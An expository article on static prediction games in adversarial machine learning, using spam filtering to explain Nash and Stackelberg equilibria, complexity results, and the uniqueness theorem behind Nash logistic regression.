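# Static prediction games: learning against an adversary who moves once

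## Learning when someone changes the data in response

A static prediction game is a mathematical model of machine learning against an opponent. One player, the learner, chooses a predictive model, and the other, the adversary, changes the data that the model will be applied to. The usual example is spam filtering, where the operator of an email service sets up a filter and a spammer rewrites messages. Each player chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, and each player's outcome depends on both choices.

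Brückner and Scheffer, two computer scientists at the University of Potsdam, introduced the model in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009). *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (2012), which they wrote with Kanzow, is its fullest journal treatment.

### Training a spam filter

A spam filter is a classifier, a rule that assigns each object to one of a few classes, here spam or legitimate mail. To build one, the operator collects messages that people have already sorted (the training data) and runs a learning algorithm that looks for a rule that fits them. The rule then has to work on new messages (the test data).

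Many classifiers rest on a linear score. The filter turns a message into a list of numbers, its features, such as 1 if a certain word occurs and 0 if it doesn't. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x)

Here φ₁(x) is the first feature of message x, w₁ is its weight, and so on through all m features. A positive score means spam and a negative one means legitimate mail. For example, a toy filter might use four words with these weights: "prize" +2, "winner" +1.5, "meeting" −1 and "attached" −1.5. A message that contains "prize" and "winner" scores 3.5, so the filter blocks it.

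A loss function measures how bad a score is, given the true class of the message. The zero-one loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, but finding the weights that minimise it is computationally intractable in general, so practitioners use smoother substitutes such as the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), where y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. For the spam message with a score of 3.5, the logistic loss is about 0.03. If the score were −0.5, the loss would be about 0.97.

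Regularisation guards against fitting the training data too closely. A filter with thousands of features can classify its training messages correctly by giving large weights to words that appeared in a few of them by chance, but it then does worse on new mail. The algorithm therefore minimises the average loss plus a penalty on large weights, typically a constant times half the sum of the squared weights. A larger constant keeps the weights smaller.

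All of this relies on the standard assumption in learning theory that training and test data are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. If that holds, a given filter's average error on past mail approaches its expected error on future mail as the sample grows, so a low error on a large sample of past mail is good evidence of a low error later.

### When the sender reacts

Suppose the sender of the blocked message finds out, or guesses, what the filter looks for. Adding a line about a meeting and an attached file lowers the score from 3.5 to 1, which the filter still classifies as spam. Writing "winner" with a full stop in the middle, so that the filter no longer recognises the word, lowers the score by another 1.5 to −0.5, and the message goes through, advertising the same thing as before. The weights fit the old mail as well as before, but the new mail comes from a different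 distribution because the sender changed it in response to the weights.

Real senders did both of these things. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) recount in *Adversarial Classification* that simple statistical filters were quite successful at first, until spammers began inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Operators modified their filters to catch these tricks, and spammers moved on to new ones. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek list padding spam with words typical of legitimate email among the most common techniques.

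Machine learning has long had methods for data that change over time. As people's vocabulary shifts and companies redesign their newsletters, a spam filter can keep up by giving more weight to recent mail. Dalvi and colleagues explained that these methods aren't enough against an adversary, because they allow the source of the data to change over time but not as a function of the classifier. If the toy filter above learns to treat the broken-up "winner" as a sign of spam, that update gives the sender a reason to drop the spelling and try another.

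The same thing happens outside email. Credit card fraudsters choose amounts and types of business that won't set off the card company's alarms. Webmasters rearrange pages and links to climb in search rankings, and search companies then rework the rankings. Brückner's (2012) doctoral dissertation, *Prediction Games*, also includes drug selection. A doctor uses a model to choose a therapy, the choice of drug affects which resistant strains emerge, and the model's predictions about that therapy become outdated. In this literature, an "adversary" is present whenever the data respond to the model in a way that hurts the person using it, even if, as with a virus, there is no intent.

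The adversary also can't change the data however it likes. As Dalvi and colleagues observed, a spammer won't rewrite a message so much that it no longer helps to sell the product. The penalty for moving the data away from their original form is called the transformation cost. The operator has conflicting concerns too. Spam that gets through takes up storage and processing time, but blocking a customer's legitimate mail can do the business far more damage. To pick a good filter, the operator needs some idea of which disguises the sender will find worthwhile, and that depends in turn on the filter.

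### Two players and four outcomes

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people, called players, decide. A player's strategy is a plan of action, which is a single choice when all players move once, at the same time. The strategy is pure if the player picks that choice directly, and mixed if the player draws it at random with chosen probabilities. Every combination of choices gives each player a cost, which the player wants to keep low. Small examples are easier to read in payoffs, which are costs with the sign reversed, so higher is better.

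In this invented game, the operator of a filter plays against a bulk sender. The operator can be lenient and let doubtful messages through, or strict and block them. The sender can be restrained and mail a modest number of likely customers, or flood the service with as many messages as possible. The first number in each cell is the operator's payoff and the second is the sender's.

| | Sender: restrained | Sender: flood |
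|---|---|---|
| **Operator: lenient** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Operator: strict** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the filter is lenient and the sender is restrained, the inbox is tolerable and the sender does decent business. If the sender floods a lenient filter, the sender does very well and the operator's service suffers badly. A strict filter blocks everything from a restrained sender. It also blocks most of a flood, but a few messages get through, and the operator pays to process the blocked ones.

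The game is static because the players choose without seeing each other's choice, as in rock-paper-scissors. It is also a game of complete information, which means that each player knows the other's possible moves and payoffs, though not necessarily which move the other has chosen. Dalvi and colleagues also made this strong assumption. They conceded that it is unlikely to hold in practice, but thought each side could usually make a rough guess at the other's parameters.

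A player's best response is the choice with the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the sender is restrained, the operator gets 3 from a lenient filter and 4 from a strict one. If the sender floods, the operator gets 0 from a lenient filter and 1 from a strict one. A strict filter is therefore the operator's best response either way. Flooding is always the sender's best response, because it gets the sender 5 instead of 3 against a lenient filter and 1 instead of 0 against a strict one.

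A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by deviating alone; in other words, each choice is a best response to the other. Write *a* for the learner's choice, *b* for the adversary's, and C_L and C_A for their costs. Then (*a*\*, *b*\*) is a Nash equilibrium if

C_L(*a*\*, *b*\*) ≤ C_L(*a*, *b*\*) for every *a*, and C_A(*a*\*, *b*\*) ≤ C_A(*a*\*, *b*) for every *b*.

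Only strict/flood in the table passes this test. Both players would switch from lenient/restrained, the operator would switch from lenient/flood, and the sender would switch from strict/restrained. Randomising adds no other equilibrium. Strict beats lenient by one point in both columns, so an operator who is lenient with a probability of 10% loses 0.1 points on average, whatever the sender does. The sender likewise loses by choosing restraint with any probability above zero.

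Yet strict/flood gives each player a payoff of 1, while lenient/restrained would give each of them 3. They can't reach the better outcome in a single round, because each player would do better by not holding back, even with an assurance that the other would hold back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it shows that an equilibrium, where no player has a reason to change strategy alone, can be bad for everyone.

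Nash equilibrium also describes a steady state without explaining how players reach it, and a game may have several equilibria or, in pure strategies, none. If there are two equilibria, each player may aim for a different one, and both can do very badly as a result. Dalvi and colleagues objected more fundamentally that equilibrium play assumes an opponent who plays optimally, which they considered highly unrealistic for spam. They preferred to start with a classifier built without considering an adversary, work out the adversary's best plan against it, and then work out the best classifier against that plan. Brückner and colleagues accept that a Nash strategy makes sense only under certain conditions, including that both players act rationally and that the game has exactly one equilibrium.

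### Moving first, and expecting the worst

The outcome can change if one player commits before the other. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader chooses first, anticipating the follower's best response, and the follower sees that choice and responds. In the table above, committing first does not change the outcome. The follower floods whichever filter the operator announces, so the operator gets a payoff of 0 from a lenient filter and 1 from a strict one, and picks strict.

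But if flooding a lenient filter earns the sender 2 instead of 5, perhaps because the computers needed to send so much mail have become more expensive, the sender's best response to leniency becomes restraint. When both players move at once, strict/flood is still the only Nash equilibrium, because strict is better for the operator whatever the sender does. When the operator moves first, committing to leniency leads to restraint and gives the operator 3, while committing to strictness still gives it only 1. The operator therefore chooses leniency, and both players get 3. The commitment has to be binding, because otherwise the operator could gain by switching to strict after the sender settled on restraint, which would pay 4, and a sender who expected the switch would flood.

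Each player in this version also moves only once, but the game isn't static. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, class it among the simplest dynamic games, because the follower knows something that the leader did not know when choosing. Which version fits depends on what the adversary can find out. The Stackelberg model suits a filter that a company releases for customers to install, because senders can examine it and test their messages against it. Brückner suggests that filtering outgoing mail is closer to simultaneous play, because a sender who guesses wrong is likely to lose the account before there is time to adjust.

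An operator unwilling to predict the sender's move can use a minimax strategy, which minimizes a player's highest possible cost. The learner picks the *a* for which the maximum of C_L(*a*, *b*) over all *b* is lowest. In the table, the operator's lowest payoff is 0 when lenient and 1 when strict, so this rule also selects strict.

This caution is easiest to justify in a zero-sum game, where one player's loss is exactly the other's gain, so an adversary pursuing its own interests does the learner as much harm as it can. The operator and the sender are not in a zero-sum game, because each would gain two points if they moved from strict/flood to lenient/restrained. Brückner and colleagues make the same point with a fraudster who wants to profit from stolen account details. That aim conflicts with the email provider's aim of catching spam without blocking legitimate mail, but it isn't the exact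 opposite. A provider who assumes it is will guard against attacks that no fraudster would find worthwhile, and may end up with a worse filter.

Operators and senders usually meet more than once. A repeated game is the same single-round game, called the stage game, played many times by players who remember earlier rounds. Memory alone need not change how they play. A myopic player considers only the current round, so strict is still the best choice every time for a myopic operator, and flood for a myopic sender. Players who care about later rounds can have reason to hold back.

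## How a many-agent problem is cut down to one move each

An email service handles mail from thousands of senders, other services filter mail from the same senders, and all of them adjust as they learn more. A partially observable stochastic game is a general model of such situations, in which several agents act over many steps in a changing world that none of them sees in full. Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *Competition adds complexity*, build it from these parts, shown here with email as the example:

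- a set of agents, such as senders and filter operators
- a set of states, where a state might record which filters are running and which accounts the operators have blocked
- a set of actions, such as sending a certain message or installing a certain filter
- an observation for each agent in each state (a sender may see only which messages bounced)
- the probability of moving from one state to another, given what all the agents do
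- a reward for each agent, which depends on the state and on everyone's actions

An agent follows a policy, a rule that picks an action based on everything the agent has observed so far. The agent's goal is a policy with a high expected total reward over the whole run.

A static prediction game has two players, who each make one choice, and no changing state. Reducing the many-agent problem to this game takes five simplifications, each an assumption about how senders and operators behave.

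### Five simplifications

The most drastic simplification removes time. Brückner describes spam filtering as an ongoing process, but assumes that it splits into separate rounds and that each player minimises only the cost of the current one. There is then no state to track, and a policy becomes a single choice. He argues that spammers rent botnets (networks of hijacked computers) to send mail in batches and want each campaign to make money, while an operator can't let a filter perform badly today so that it will perform better later. Players may still use what they learned earlier, and last round's mail can become part of the next training sample. But no player accepts a worse result now just to learn about the opponent, so the assumption fails for a spammer who sends a trial batch to see what gets blocked. Brückner also had practical reasons for the assumption, since a longer game is harder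 to solve and testing a strategy for it would mean playing several rounds against a real adversary.

All senders, honest and abusive, then become one player, and all filter operators become another. Brückner argues that senders can be merged because they have no conflict with each other, since a shop loses when its invoice lands in the spam folder and a spammer loses when an advert does. That is true of delivery, but spammers may compete for the same customers, and a flood from one sender can lead an operator to tighten the filter for everyone. The merged player can give more weight to messages from senders with more at stake, but the model leaves out rivalry between senders.

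The learner's model also stays fixed once chosen. The operator picks the filter's weights before the new mail arrives and applies them to all of it. The assumption describes a filter that stays in place for a whole campaign better than one that changes whenever a user reports a message.

The game also assumes complete information, so the operator has to know how much a spammer loses when a message is blocked and how much effort it takes to rewrite one. Brückner considered a Bayesian game, in which players assign probabilities to what they don't know. He decided against it because having to model the distribution of future mail would make the game much more complex. Later models relax the assumption of complete information.

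Finally, Brückner and colleagues represent the adversary's action as a change to the training sample. A real spammer writes new templates, which change the probability distribution of the mail from *p* to *ṗ*. Ideally, the learner would minimise its expected loss under *ṗ*, but it can't calculate that loss because it doesn't know *ṗ*. In the model, the adversary therefore alters the messages that the learner already has. It moves each one to where the new way of writing would have put it, and incurs a penalty that depends on how far the sample has moved. This assumes that old messages, suitably altered, are a good guide to new ones. A campaign for a product that no earlier spam mentioned would be hard to represent this way.

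### The two cost functions

After these steps, the learner chooses a list of weights *w*, the adversary chooses a changed sample Ḋ, and their costs are:

C_L(w, Ḋ) = Σᵢ c_L,i · ℓ_L(f_w(ẋᵢ), yᵢ) + ρ_L · Ω_L(w)

C_A(w, Ḋ) = Σᵢ c_A,i · ℓ_A(f_w(ẋᵢ), yᵢ) + ρ_A · Ω_A(D, Ḋ)

The sums run over the n training messages. Brückner and colleagues number the players −1 and +1 and write θ̂ for the costs, but otherwise the formulas are theirs. The symbols mean the following:

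- D is the original training sample, made up of messages xᵢ and their true classes yᵢ (+1 for spam, −1 for legitimate mail). Ḋ is the same sample after the adversary has changed each xᵢ to ẋᵢ. The classes stay the same, because rewording spam doesn't make it legitimate.
- f_w(ẋᵢ) is the score that a filter with weights w gives to the changed message.
- ℓ_L and ℓ_A are the learner's and the adversary's loss functions.
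- c_L,i and c_A,i are positive cost factors that express how much message i matters to each player. Each player's factors add up to 1.
- Ω_L(w) is the learner's regulariser, typically a penalty on large weights.
- Ω_A(D, Ḋ) is the transformation cost, which grows with the distance between the original sample and the changed one.
- ρ_L and ρ_A are positive numbers that set how heavily each penalty counts.

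Ḋ is a hypothetical version of the old mail, not the test data. The real test messages arrive only after both players have committed to their moves. The learner therefore still needs a regulariser, because weights that fit Ḋ too closely may do badly on the real messages.

The toy filter from earlier, which gave a score of 3.5 to a spam message containing "prize" and "winner", shows how the adversary's cost works. Suppose this is the only message, the sender's loss is log(1 + e^f), where f is the score, and the transformation cost is half the number of changed features.

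| Version of the message | Score | Sender's loss | Transformation cost | Total if ρ_A = 1 | Total if ρ_A = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.5 | 3.53 | 0 | 3.53 | 3.53 |
| "meeting" and "attached" added | 1 | 1.31 | 1 | 2.31 | 6.31 |
| "winner" also broken up | −0.5 | 0.47 | 1.5 | 1.97 | 7.97 |

When changes are penalized lightly (ρ_A = 1), the full disguise is the best of the three versions for the sender. When they are penalized heavily (ρ_A = 5), the sender does better to leave the message alone, even though the filter will block it. At ρ_A = 1, the full disguise lowers the sender's total cost by 1.56 and raises the learner's logistic loss by 0.94, so the game isn't zero-sum. A different list of weights would change every score in the table and might change which version is best for the sender.

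### When to play the equilibrium, and who moves first

Brückner and colleagues argue that it is rational to play a Nash equilibrium of this game only if four conditions hold:

1. Both players act simultaneously.
2. Both have full knowledge of both cost functions and of all the choices open to each player.
3. Both act rationally, in the sense of securing their own lowest possible cost.
4. The game has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

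Uniqueness depends mathematically on the loss functions, cost factors and regularisers, and Brückner and colleagues prove a theorem about when it holds. The other conditions are about the world, and whether they are adequate depends on the application. Brückner and colleagues write that an operator who can add every new batch of mail to the training data and update the filter is better modelled as playing the static game repeatedly, with simultaneous moves in each round.

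Simultaneity is also only one of three possible orders of play, and Brückner's dissertation studies all of them.

If both players move at once, each has to guess the other's choice from the cost functions and from past behaviour. In Brückner's example of outgoing mail, the operator has as little time to adjust as the spammer, because other email services may block a server that lets spam out.

If the learner moves first, as when a company releases a filter for customers to install, each release has to keep working whatever senders do until the next release. The learner then has to solve one optimisation problem inside another, which is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the input.

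If the adversary moves first, the learner sees the new messages before it chooses a model, but not their true classes. For example, an operator filtering mail on its own server has the incoming messages, but users report spam late or never. The learner no longer has to predict the adversary's move, but it still has to handle the difference in distribution between the labelled old mail and the unlabelled new mail, which statisticians call covariate shift. Methods for covariate shift typically give more weight to old messages that resemble the new ones.

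### What the reduction saves in computation

The general game is hard to solve even when nobody is hostile. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) studies agents who share a single goal and act for a limited number of steps. With one agent who sees the whole state, an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time. If that agent sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and it probably has no polynomial-time algorithm. With two or more agents who each have their own partial view, the problem is NEXP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Such a problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, and solving it most likely takes doubly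 exponential time in the worst case, where the exponent itself grows exponentially.

To prove that the problem is hard, Bernstein and colleagues start with the puzzle of covering a huge square grid with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match, which is already known to be NEXP-complete. They turn it into a game in which each of two agents sees one randomly chosen position on the grid and names a tile for it. The agents lose a point if their positions are the same and their tiles differ, or if their positions are adjacent and their tiles don't match. Neither agent knows which position the other has seen, so they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if both follow the same correct tiling of the entire grid. The game stays small because it describes each position bit by bit, but the grid is exponentially larger.

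Competition makes the problem harder. Goldsmith and Mundhenk split the agents into two equal teams and asked whether one team has policies that give each of its members a positive expected reward, whatever the other team does. For teams of two or more, this problem is complete for NEXP^NP, the class NEXP with the added ability to get instant answers to problems in NP (problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time). Roughly, solving it means guessing a plan for one team and then checking it against every plan of the other. They also found that much of the difficulty comes from memory. If each agent has to react the same way whenever it makes the same observation, the cooperative problem drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete.

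Equilibria can be hard to compute in games played over many steps with a changing state, even when all players observe that state. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) shows this for coarse correlated equilibria, a looser solution than a Nash equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the players choose their actions according to a shared random draw, and none of them would gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. Standard methods find one efficiently in a single-round game. In a stochastic game, finding even an approximate one is PPAD-hard if the players' behaviour must be stationary, meaning that it depends on the current state but not on the number of steps played. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. The result holds even for two players who take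 turns, if the equilibrium condition must apply in every state. If the condition must apply only on average over starting states, the proof relies on an unproven conjecture.

The problem becomes tractable again if behaviour may depend on the step number, so the hardness comes from combining many steps with a fixed rule. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) extends the hardness result to two-player games in which only one player's actions affect the next state and each player has only two actions.

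All these results concern the hardest cases in a broad class of games, so a particular model of spam filtering might have structure that makes it easier to solve. Still, someone who starts from the general model can't count on a method that works in every case.

### Why one round is not enough

Reducing the game to a single round removes the hidden state and the long plans, but it doesn't make the game easy to solve. Daskalakis and colleagues cite two earlier papers (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou; Chen, Deng and Teng) for the result that finding a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general, even in a single-round game. Two-player zero-sum games are an exception because linear programming, a standard optimisation method, solves them efficiently. The game between the operator and the sender isn't zero-sum, so the exception doesn't apply to it.

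The number of choices can also be enormous. If a message is described by whether each of four words is present or absent, there are 16 possible messages. A classifier can label each one as spam or legitimate, so there are 2^16, or 65,536, possible classifiers. With ten words, there are 1,024 possible messages and 2^1024 classifiers, a number with more than 300 digits. Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that the best general algorithms take exponential time in the number of choices, and that this number is itself doubly exponential in the number of features.

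A game may have no equilibrium without randomisation. In *Network Economics*, Loiseau (2016) describes an attacker who can attack a network or not, and a defender who can monitor it or not. If the defender monitors, the attacker prefers not to attack. If the attacker doesn't attack, the defender prefers to save the cost of monitoring. But if the defender doesn't monitor, the attacker prefers to attack, and then the defender prefers to monitor. Whichever pair of choices they make, at least one player would want to switch.

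Brückner and colleagues rule this out by assuming convexity. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, so the function can't have two separate valleys with a hill between them. They require convex, smooth loss functions and strongly convex regularisers, which curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Each player's set of choices must be bounded, include its boundary, and contain every point on a straight line between any two of its members. Under these conditions, the game has at least one Nash equilibrium in pure strategies.

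Brückner's dissertation explains the idea with two players who each choose a number between 0 and 1. On a square with the learner's choice along the bottom and the adversary's up the side, the adversary's best responses form a curve from the left edge to the right, and the learner's form one from the bottom edge to the top. If neither curve has a gap, they must cross, and at the crossing each choice is a best response to the other. Strong convexity prevents gaps because it gives each player's cost a single lowest point, which shifts gradually as the other player's choice changes. If a cost had two local minima, the lowest point could jump from one to the other, and the curves could fail to cross.

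In the toy filter, a word is either present or absent, but a set that contains only 0 and 1 isn't convex, so the adversary must also be free to choose values such as 0.4, even if no actual message corresponds to them. Convexity also doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium is easy to find. In an ordinary table game where players choose probabilities, each player's expected cost is linear in its own probabilities, and therefore convex, yet finding an equilibrium is still hard in general. Brückner and colleagues rely on further conditions that make the equilibrium unique in order to compute it.

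### An earlier one-round model

Dalvi and colleagues had already modelled spam filtering with one move for each player in 2004, but they mostly avoided searching for an equilibrium. They proved that one exists in a special case, where each possible change to a message either costs one unit or is impossible. Even there, both players would have to know the probability of every possible message to calculate it.

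In the main model, the operator's first filter is naive Bayes, a standard classifier that adds up the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. The spammer assumes that the operator isn't expecting an attack. For each spam message, the spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets it past this filter, and makes them only if they cost less than the spammer would gain from the message getting through. Finding the cheapest set is NP-hard, but rounding the scores makes the problem manageable. The operator then builds a second filter that accounts for these changes by estimating how likely it is that a spammer produced each incoming message by altering another one.

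One test used Ling-Spam, which contains 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The simulated spammer gained 20 units for every spam message that got through and lost one unit for each word it added, so adding more than about 20 words to a message would wipe out the gain. The operator's penalty for blocking a legitimate message was ten times the penalty for missing a spam message. Naive Bayes missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. The second filter missed 93. In a variant where the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, naive Bayes missed 408 and the second filter missed 164.

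When the spammer added words, the second filter also blocked no legitimate messages, while naive Bayes blocked two. Dalvi and colleagues explain that a spammer rarely sends a message without disguising it, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be legitimate.

The conditions behind these figures favoured the operator, who knew the spammer's costs and method exactly, while the spammer didn't expect the second filter. The result may not be an equilibrium, since a spammer who learned of the second filter might want to change the disguise again. Dalvi and colleagues briefly tried letting both sides continue. In each round, the spammer built a naive Bayes imitation of the current filter and attacked that. In the version with added words, play never settled, and the operator's results alternated between two levels. The innocent words that the spammer added stopped looking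 innocent once they became common in spam, and they looked innocent again after the spammer dropped them.

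## Both players move at once: the Nash equilibrium

When Dalvi and colleagues had a simulated spammer and a filter repeatedly adapt to each other, play never settled. If it had, it would have settled at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In a static prediction game, neither player can respond to the other's move, so each has to work out the equilibrium in advance from the two cost functions and rely on the other to arrive at the same one.

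### Why several equilibria are a problem

In an invented example, the operator of a filter plays against the sender of a legitimate newsletter. The newsletter has a single feature ẋ, which is positive if it follows formatting convention A, negative if it follows the opposite convention B, and 0 if it follows neither. The filter's score is wẋ, where w is the filter's weight. Both players want a low score because the newsletter gets through if the score is negative, so both losses include the term log(1 + e^(wẋ)). The operator's loss also includes a penalty of 0.25 · w²/2 for a large weight. The newsletter starts at ẋ = 0, and the sender's loss includes a penalty of 0.25 · ẋ²/2 for changing it.

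| Situation | w | ẋ | Score | Cost to each player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both settle on convention A | −1.05 | 1.05 | −1.10 | 0.425 |
| Both settle on convention B | 1.05 | −1.05 | −1.10 | 0.425 |
| Both ignore the feature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Operator expects B, sender uses A | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.524 |

Settling on A and settling on B are both Nash equilibria, much as driving on the left and driving on the right both work. Ignoring the feature is also an equilibrium. If the filter gives it no weight, the sender gains nothing by reformatting, and if the newsletter is neutral, the weight doesn't affect the newsletter's score. But this leaves both players worse off than settling on a convention.

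In the last row, the players aim at different equilibria, so the resulting mismatch is not itself an equilibrium, and the filter blocks a newsletter that both of them wanted delivered. If the two constants drop from 0.25 to 0.01, each player's cost is about 0.03 in a match and about 4.6 in a mismatch, and the mismatch cost keeps growing as the constants shrink further. Brückner and colleagues note that, in general, combining moves from different equilibria can be arbitrarily bad for both players.

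If the game has only one equilibrium and both players are rational, each can expect the other to play it and does best by playing it too. Brückner and Scheffer warned in 2009 that an adversary who accepts greater losses just to hurt the learner can make the equilibrium choice worse for the learner than a minimax strategy.

### Conditions for at least one equilibrium

In the model, the sender edits the numerical features that the filter sees, not the text itself. The symbol ẋ denotes the features of all the changed messages in one long list. The convexity and smoothness conditions described earlier guarantee at least one equilibrium in pure strategies. Smoothness here means that the loss functions and regularisers have continuous second derivatives.

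These conditions are fairly mild. The usual penalty on squared weights satisfies the condition on regularisers, and a loss function with a kink can be smoothed to satisfy the condition on losses. The limit on each player's choices can be set so wide that it never matters in practice. Letting the sender choose values between "present" and "absent" for a word matters more. Brückner and colleagues expect this freedom to produce a filter that is more defensive than necessary, but less so than one built for the worst case.

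The newsletter game satisfies these conditions if *w* and ẋ must stay between, say, −10 and 10. It still has three equilibria, so uniqueness needs further assumptions.

### The error in the 2009 proof

Brückner and Scheffer thought in 2009 that they had found a simple one. They claimed that the equilibrium is unique if, for each true class, one player's loss rises with the score and the other's falls. They set no minimum on the regularisation strengths. (The newsletter game doesn't contradict this claim, because both losses there rise with the score.)

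Their proof required a certain matrix of second derivatives to be positive definite. A square matrix M is positive definite if zᵀMz > 0 for every nonzero vector z. For a 2 × 2 matrix and z = (u, v), zᵀMz is M₁₁u² + (M₁₂ + M₂₁)uv + M₂₂v².

Brückner and Scheffer wrote the matrix as a sum and looked at the eigenvalues of the parts. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it leaves on the same line. A symmetric matrix, whose entries mirror each other across the diagonal, is positive definite exactly when all its eigenvalues are positive. The matrix of a prediction game generally isn't symmetric, because its upper rows come from the learner's cost function and its lower rows from the adversary's.

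Christian Kanzow, a mathematician at the University of Würzburg, found the flaw in 2010, according to the preprint that Brückner and colleagues released the following year. Two small matrices are enough to show what goes wrong:

```
A = | 1  10 |     B = |  1  0 |     A + B = |  2  10 |
    | 0   1 |         | 10  1 |             | 10   2 |
```

A and B each have 1 as their only eigenvalue. But A + B maps the vector (1, −1) to (−8, 8), so −8 is an eigenvalue of the sum (the other is 12). The sum of two matrices with only positive eigenvalues can therefore have a negative eigenvalue.

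A second gap is that even if all the eigenvalues of the sum were positive, a matrix that isn't symmetric might not be positive definite. The matrix A is an example, since z = (1, −1) gives zᵀAz = 1 − 10 + 1 = −8.

The earlier proof has a gap, and Brückner and colleagues describe the result as "unproven", though it could still be true. The 2012 paper, with Kanzow as a new co-author, replaces the theorem with one that has different conditions.

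### The repaired proof

The new proof begins by splitting the sender into n senders, one for each message, who all have the same cost C_A. This doesn't affect the equilibria. C_A is smooth and convex, so if changing any one message brings no gain, changing several together brings none either. The split only allows each message to be weighted separately in the calculation.

The gradient of a cost function is the list of its slopes, one for each number that the player controls. Stacking the gradients of all the players gives the pseudo-gradient:

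g(w, ẋ) = ( r₀∇_w C_L, r₁∇_ẋ₁ C_A, …, rₙ∇_ẋₙ C_A )

The r's are positive weights, fixed in advance. The name includes "pseudo" because usually no single function has these slopes. The first block comes from the learner's cost and the others from the sender's.

In 1965, the mathematician J. B. Rosen showed that a game of this kind has only one equilibrium if the pseudo-gradient is strictly monotone. This means that for any two different combinations of choices, *a* and *a*′,

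(g(a) − g(a′)) · (a − a′) > 0.

For a single variable, the condition means g is increasing. To see why it rules out a second equilibrium, suppose *a* and *a*′ are two different equilibria. At *a*, no player can lower its cost by moving towards its part of *a*′, so g(a) · (a′ − a) ≥ 0. By the same reasoning, g(a′) · (a − a′) ≥ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives (g(a) − g(a′)) · (a − a′) ≤ 0, which contradicts strict monotonicity.

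Checking every pair of points directly is impractical, so the proof uses the derivative of g. This derivative is the pseudo-Jacobian J, the same matrix that caused the problem in 2009. If J is positive definite at every allowed combination of choices, g is strictly monotone.

The argument is easiest to follow with one message, one feature and the penalties ρ_L · w²/2 and ρ_A · (ẋ − x)²/2. Write ℓ′ for the slope of a loss with respect to the score and ℓ″ for its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. If both players' losses have the same curvature, then

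```
J  =  ℓ″ · | ẋ²   wẋ |   +   | ρ_L    ℓ′_L |
           | wẋ   w² |       | ℓ′_A   ρ_A  |
```

For z = (u, v), the curvature part contributes ℓ″ · (uẋ + vw)² to zᵀJz, which is never negative when the loss is convex. The part with the slopes contributes ρ_L u² + (ℓ′_L + ℓ′_A)uv + ρ_A v². This is positive for every z other than zero exactly when

ρ_L ρ_A > ¼(ℓ′_L + ℓ′_A)².

Unlike eigenvalues, the contributions to zᵀJz simply add up, so J is positive definite if this inequality holds.

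In the general case, Brückner and colleagues split J into three matrices:

- The curvature matrix holds the second derivatives of the losses. With the weights r₀ = 1 and rᵢ = c_L,i/c_A,i, which even out the players' cost factors, its contribution is again a sum of squares and can't be negative.
- The slope matrix has the slopes of the losses off the diagonal. On the diagonal, it has the regularisation strengths multiplied by the smallest curvature of each regulariser. Its contribution is positive if the regularisation is strong enough.
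- The remainder matrix holds whatever curvature the regularisers have above their minimum, so its contribution can't be negative either.

Theorem 8 of the 2012 paper puts the pieces together. If the conditions for existence hold, the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium provided that:

1. The losses have equal curvature: ℓ″_L(f, y) = ℓ″_A(f, y) for every score f and class y.
2. The regularisation strengths satisfy ρ_L ρ_A > τ² · (Σᵢ c_L,i c_A,i) / (λ_L λ_A). Here λ_L and λ_A are the smallest curvatures of the two regularisers, and τ is the largest possible value of ½|ℓ′_L + ℓ′_A|.
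3. Either both players attach the same cost factor to each message, or the cost of changing one message a little further doesn't depend on how the sender has changed the others.

The condition on cost factors is technical, and any transformation cost that sums distances message by message satisfies it. The bound on the regularisation strengths matters more. If the sender is penalised only lightly for changing messages (ρ_A is small), the learner has to penalise large weights more heavily before the theorem applies. Brückner and colleagues find this intuitive, because a weakly regularised filter will perform poorly anyway if old mail is a bad guide to new mail. The theorem concerns only the number of equilibria, so a value of ρ_L that satisfies the bound need not be the one that filters best.

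*Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (2018) applies Rosen's condition to a game with several learners, using an approximation of their true costs. It proves that there is exactly one equilibrium, in which all the learners choose the same model.

### Nash logistic regression

The simplest game that satisfies the theorem uses the logistic loss for both players. Brückner and colleagues call it Nash logistic regression, and its costs are:

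C_L = Σᵢ c_L,i · log(1 + e^(−yᵢfᵢ)) + ρ_L · ½‖w‖²

C_A = Σᵢ c_A,i · log(1 + e^(fᵢ)) + ρ_A · (1/n) Σᵢ ½‖ẋᵢ − xᵢ‖²

Here fᵢ = w · ẋᵢ is the score of the changed message, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of a list of numbers. The learner's loss depends on the true class yᵢ, but the sender's loss doesn't, because both honest senders and spammers lose when the filter blocks their messages.

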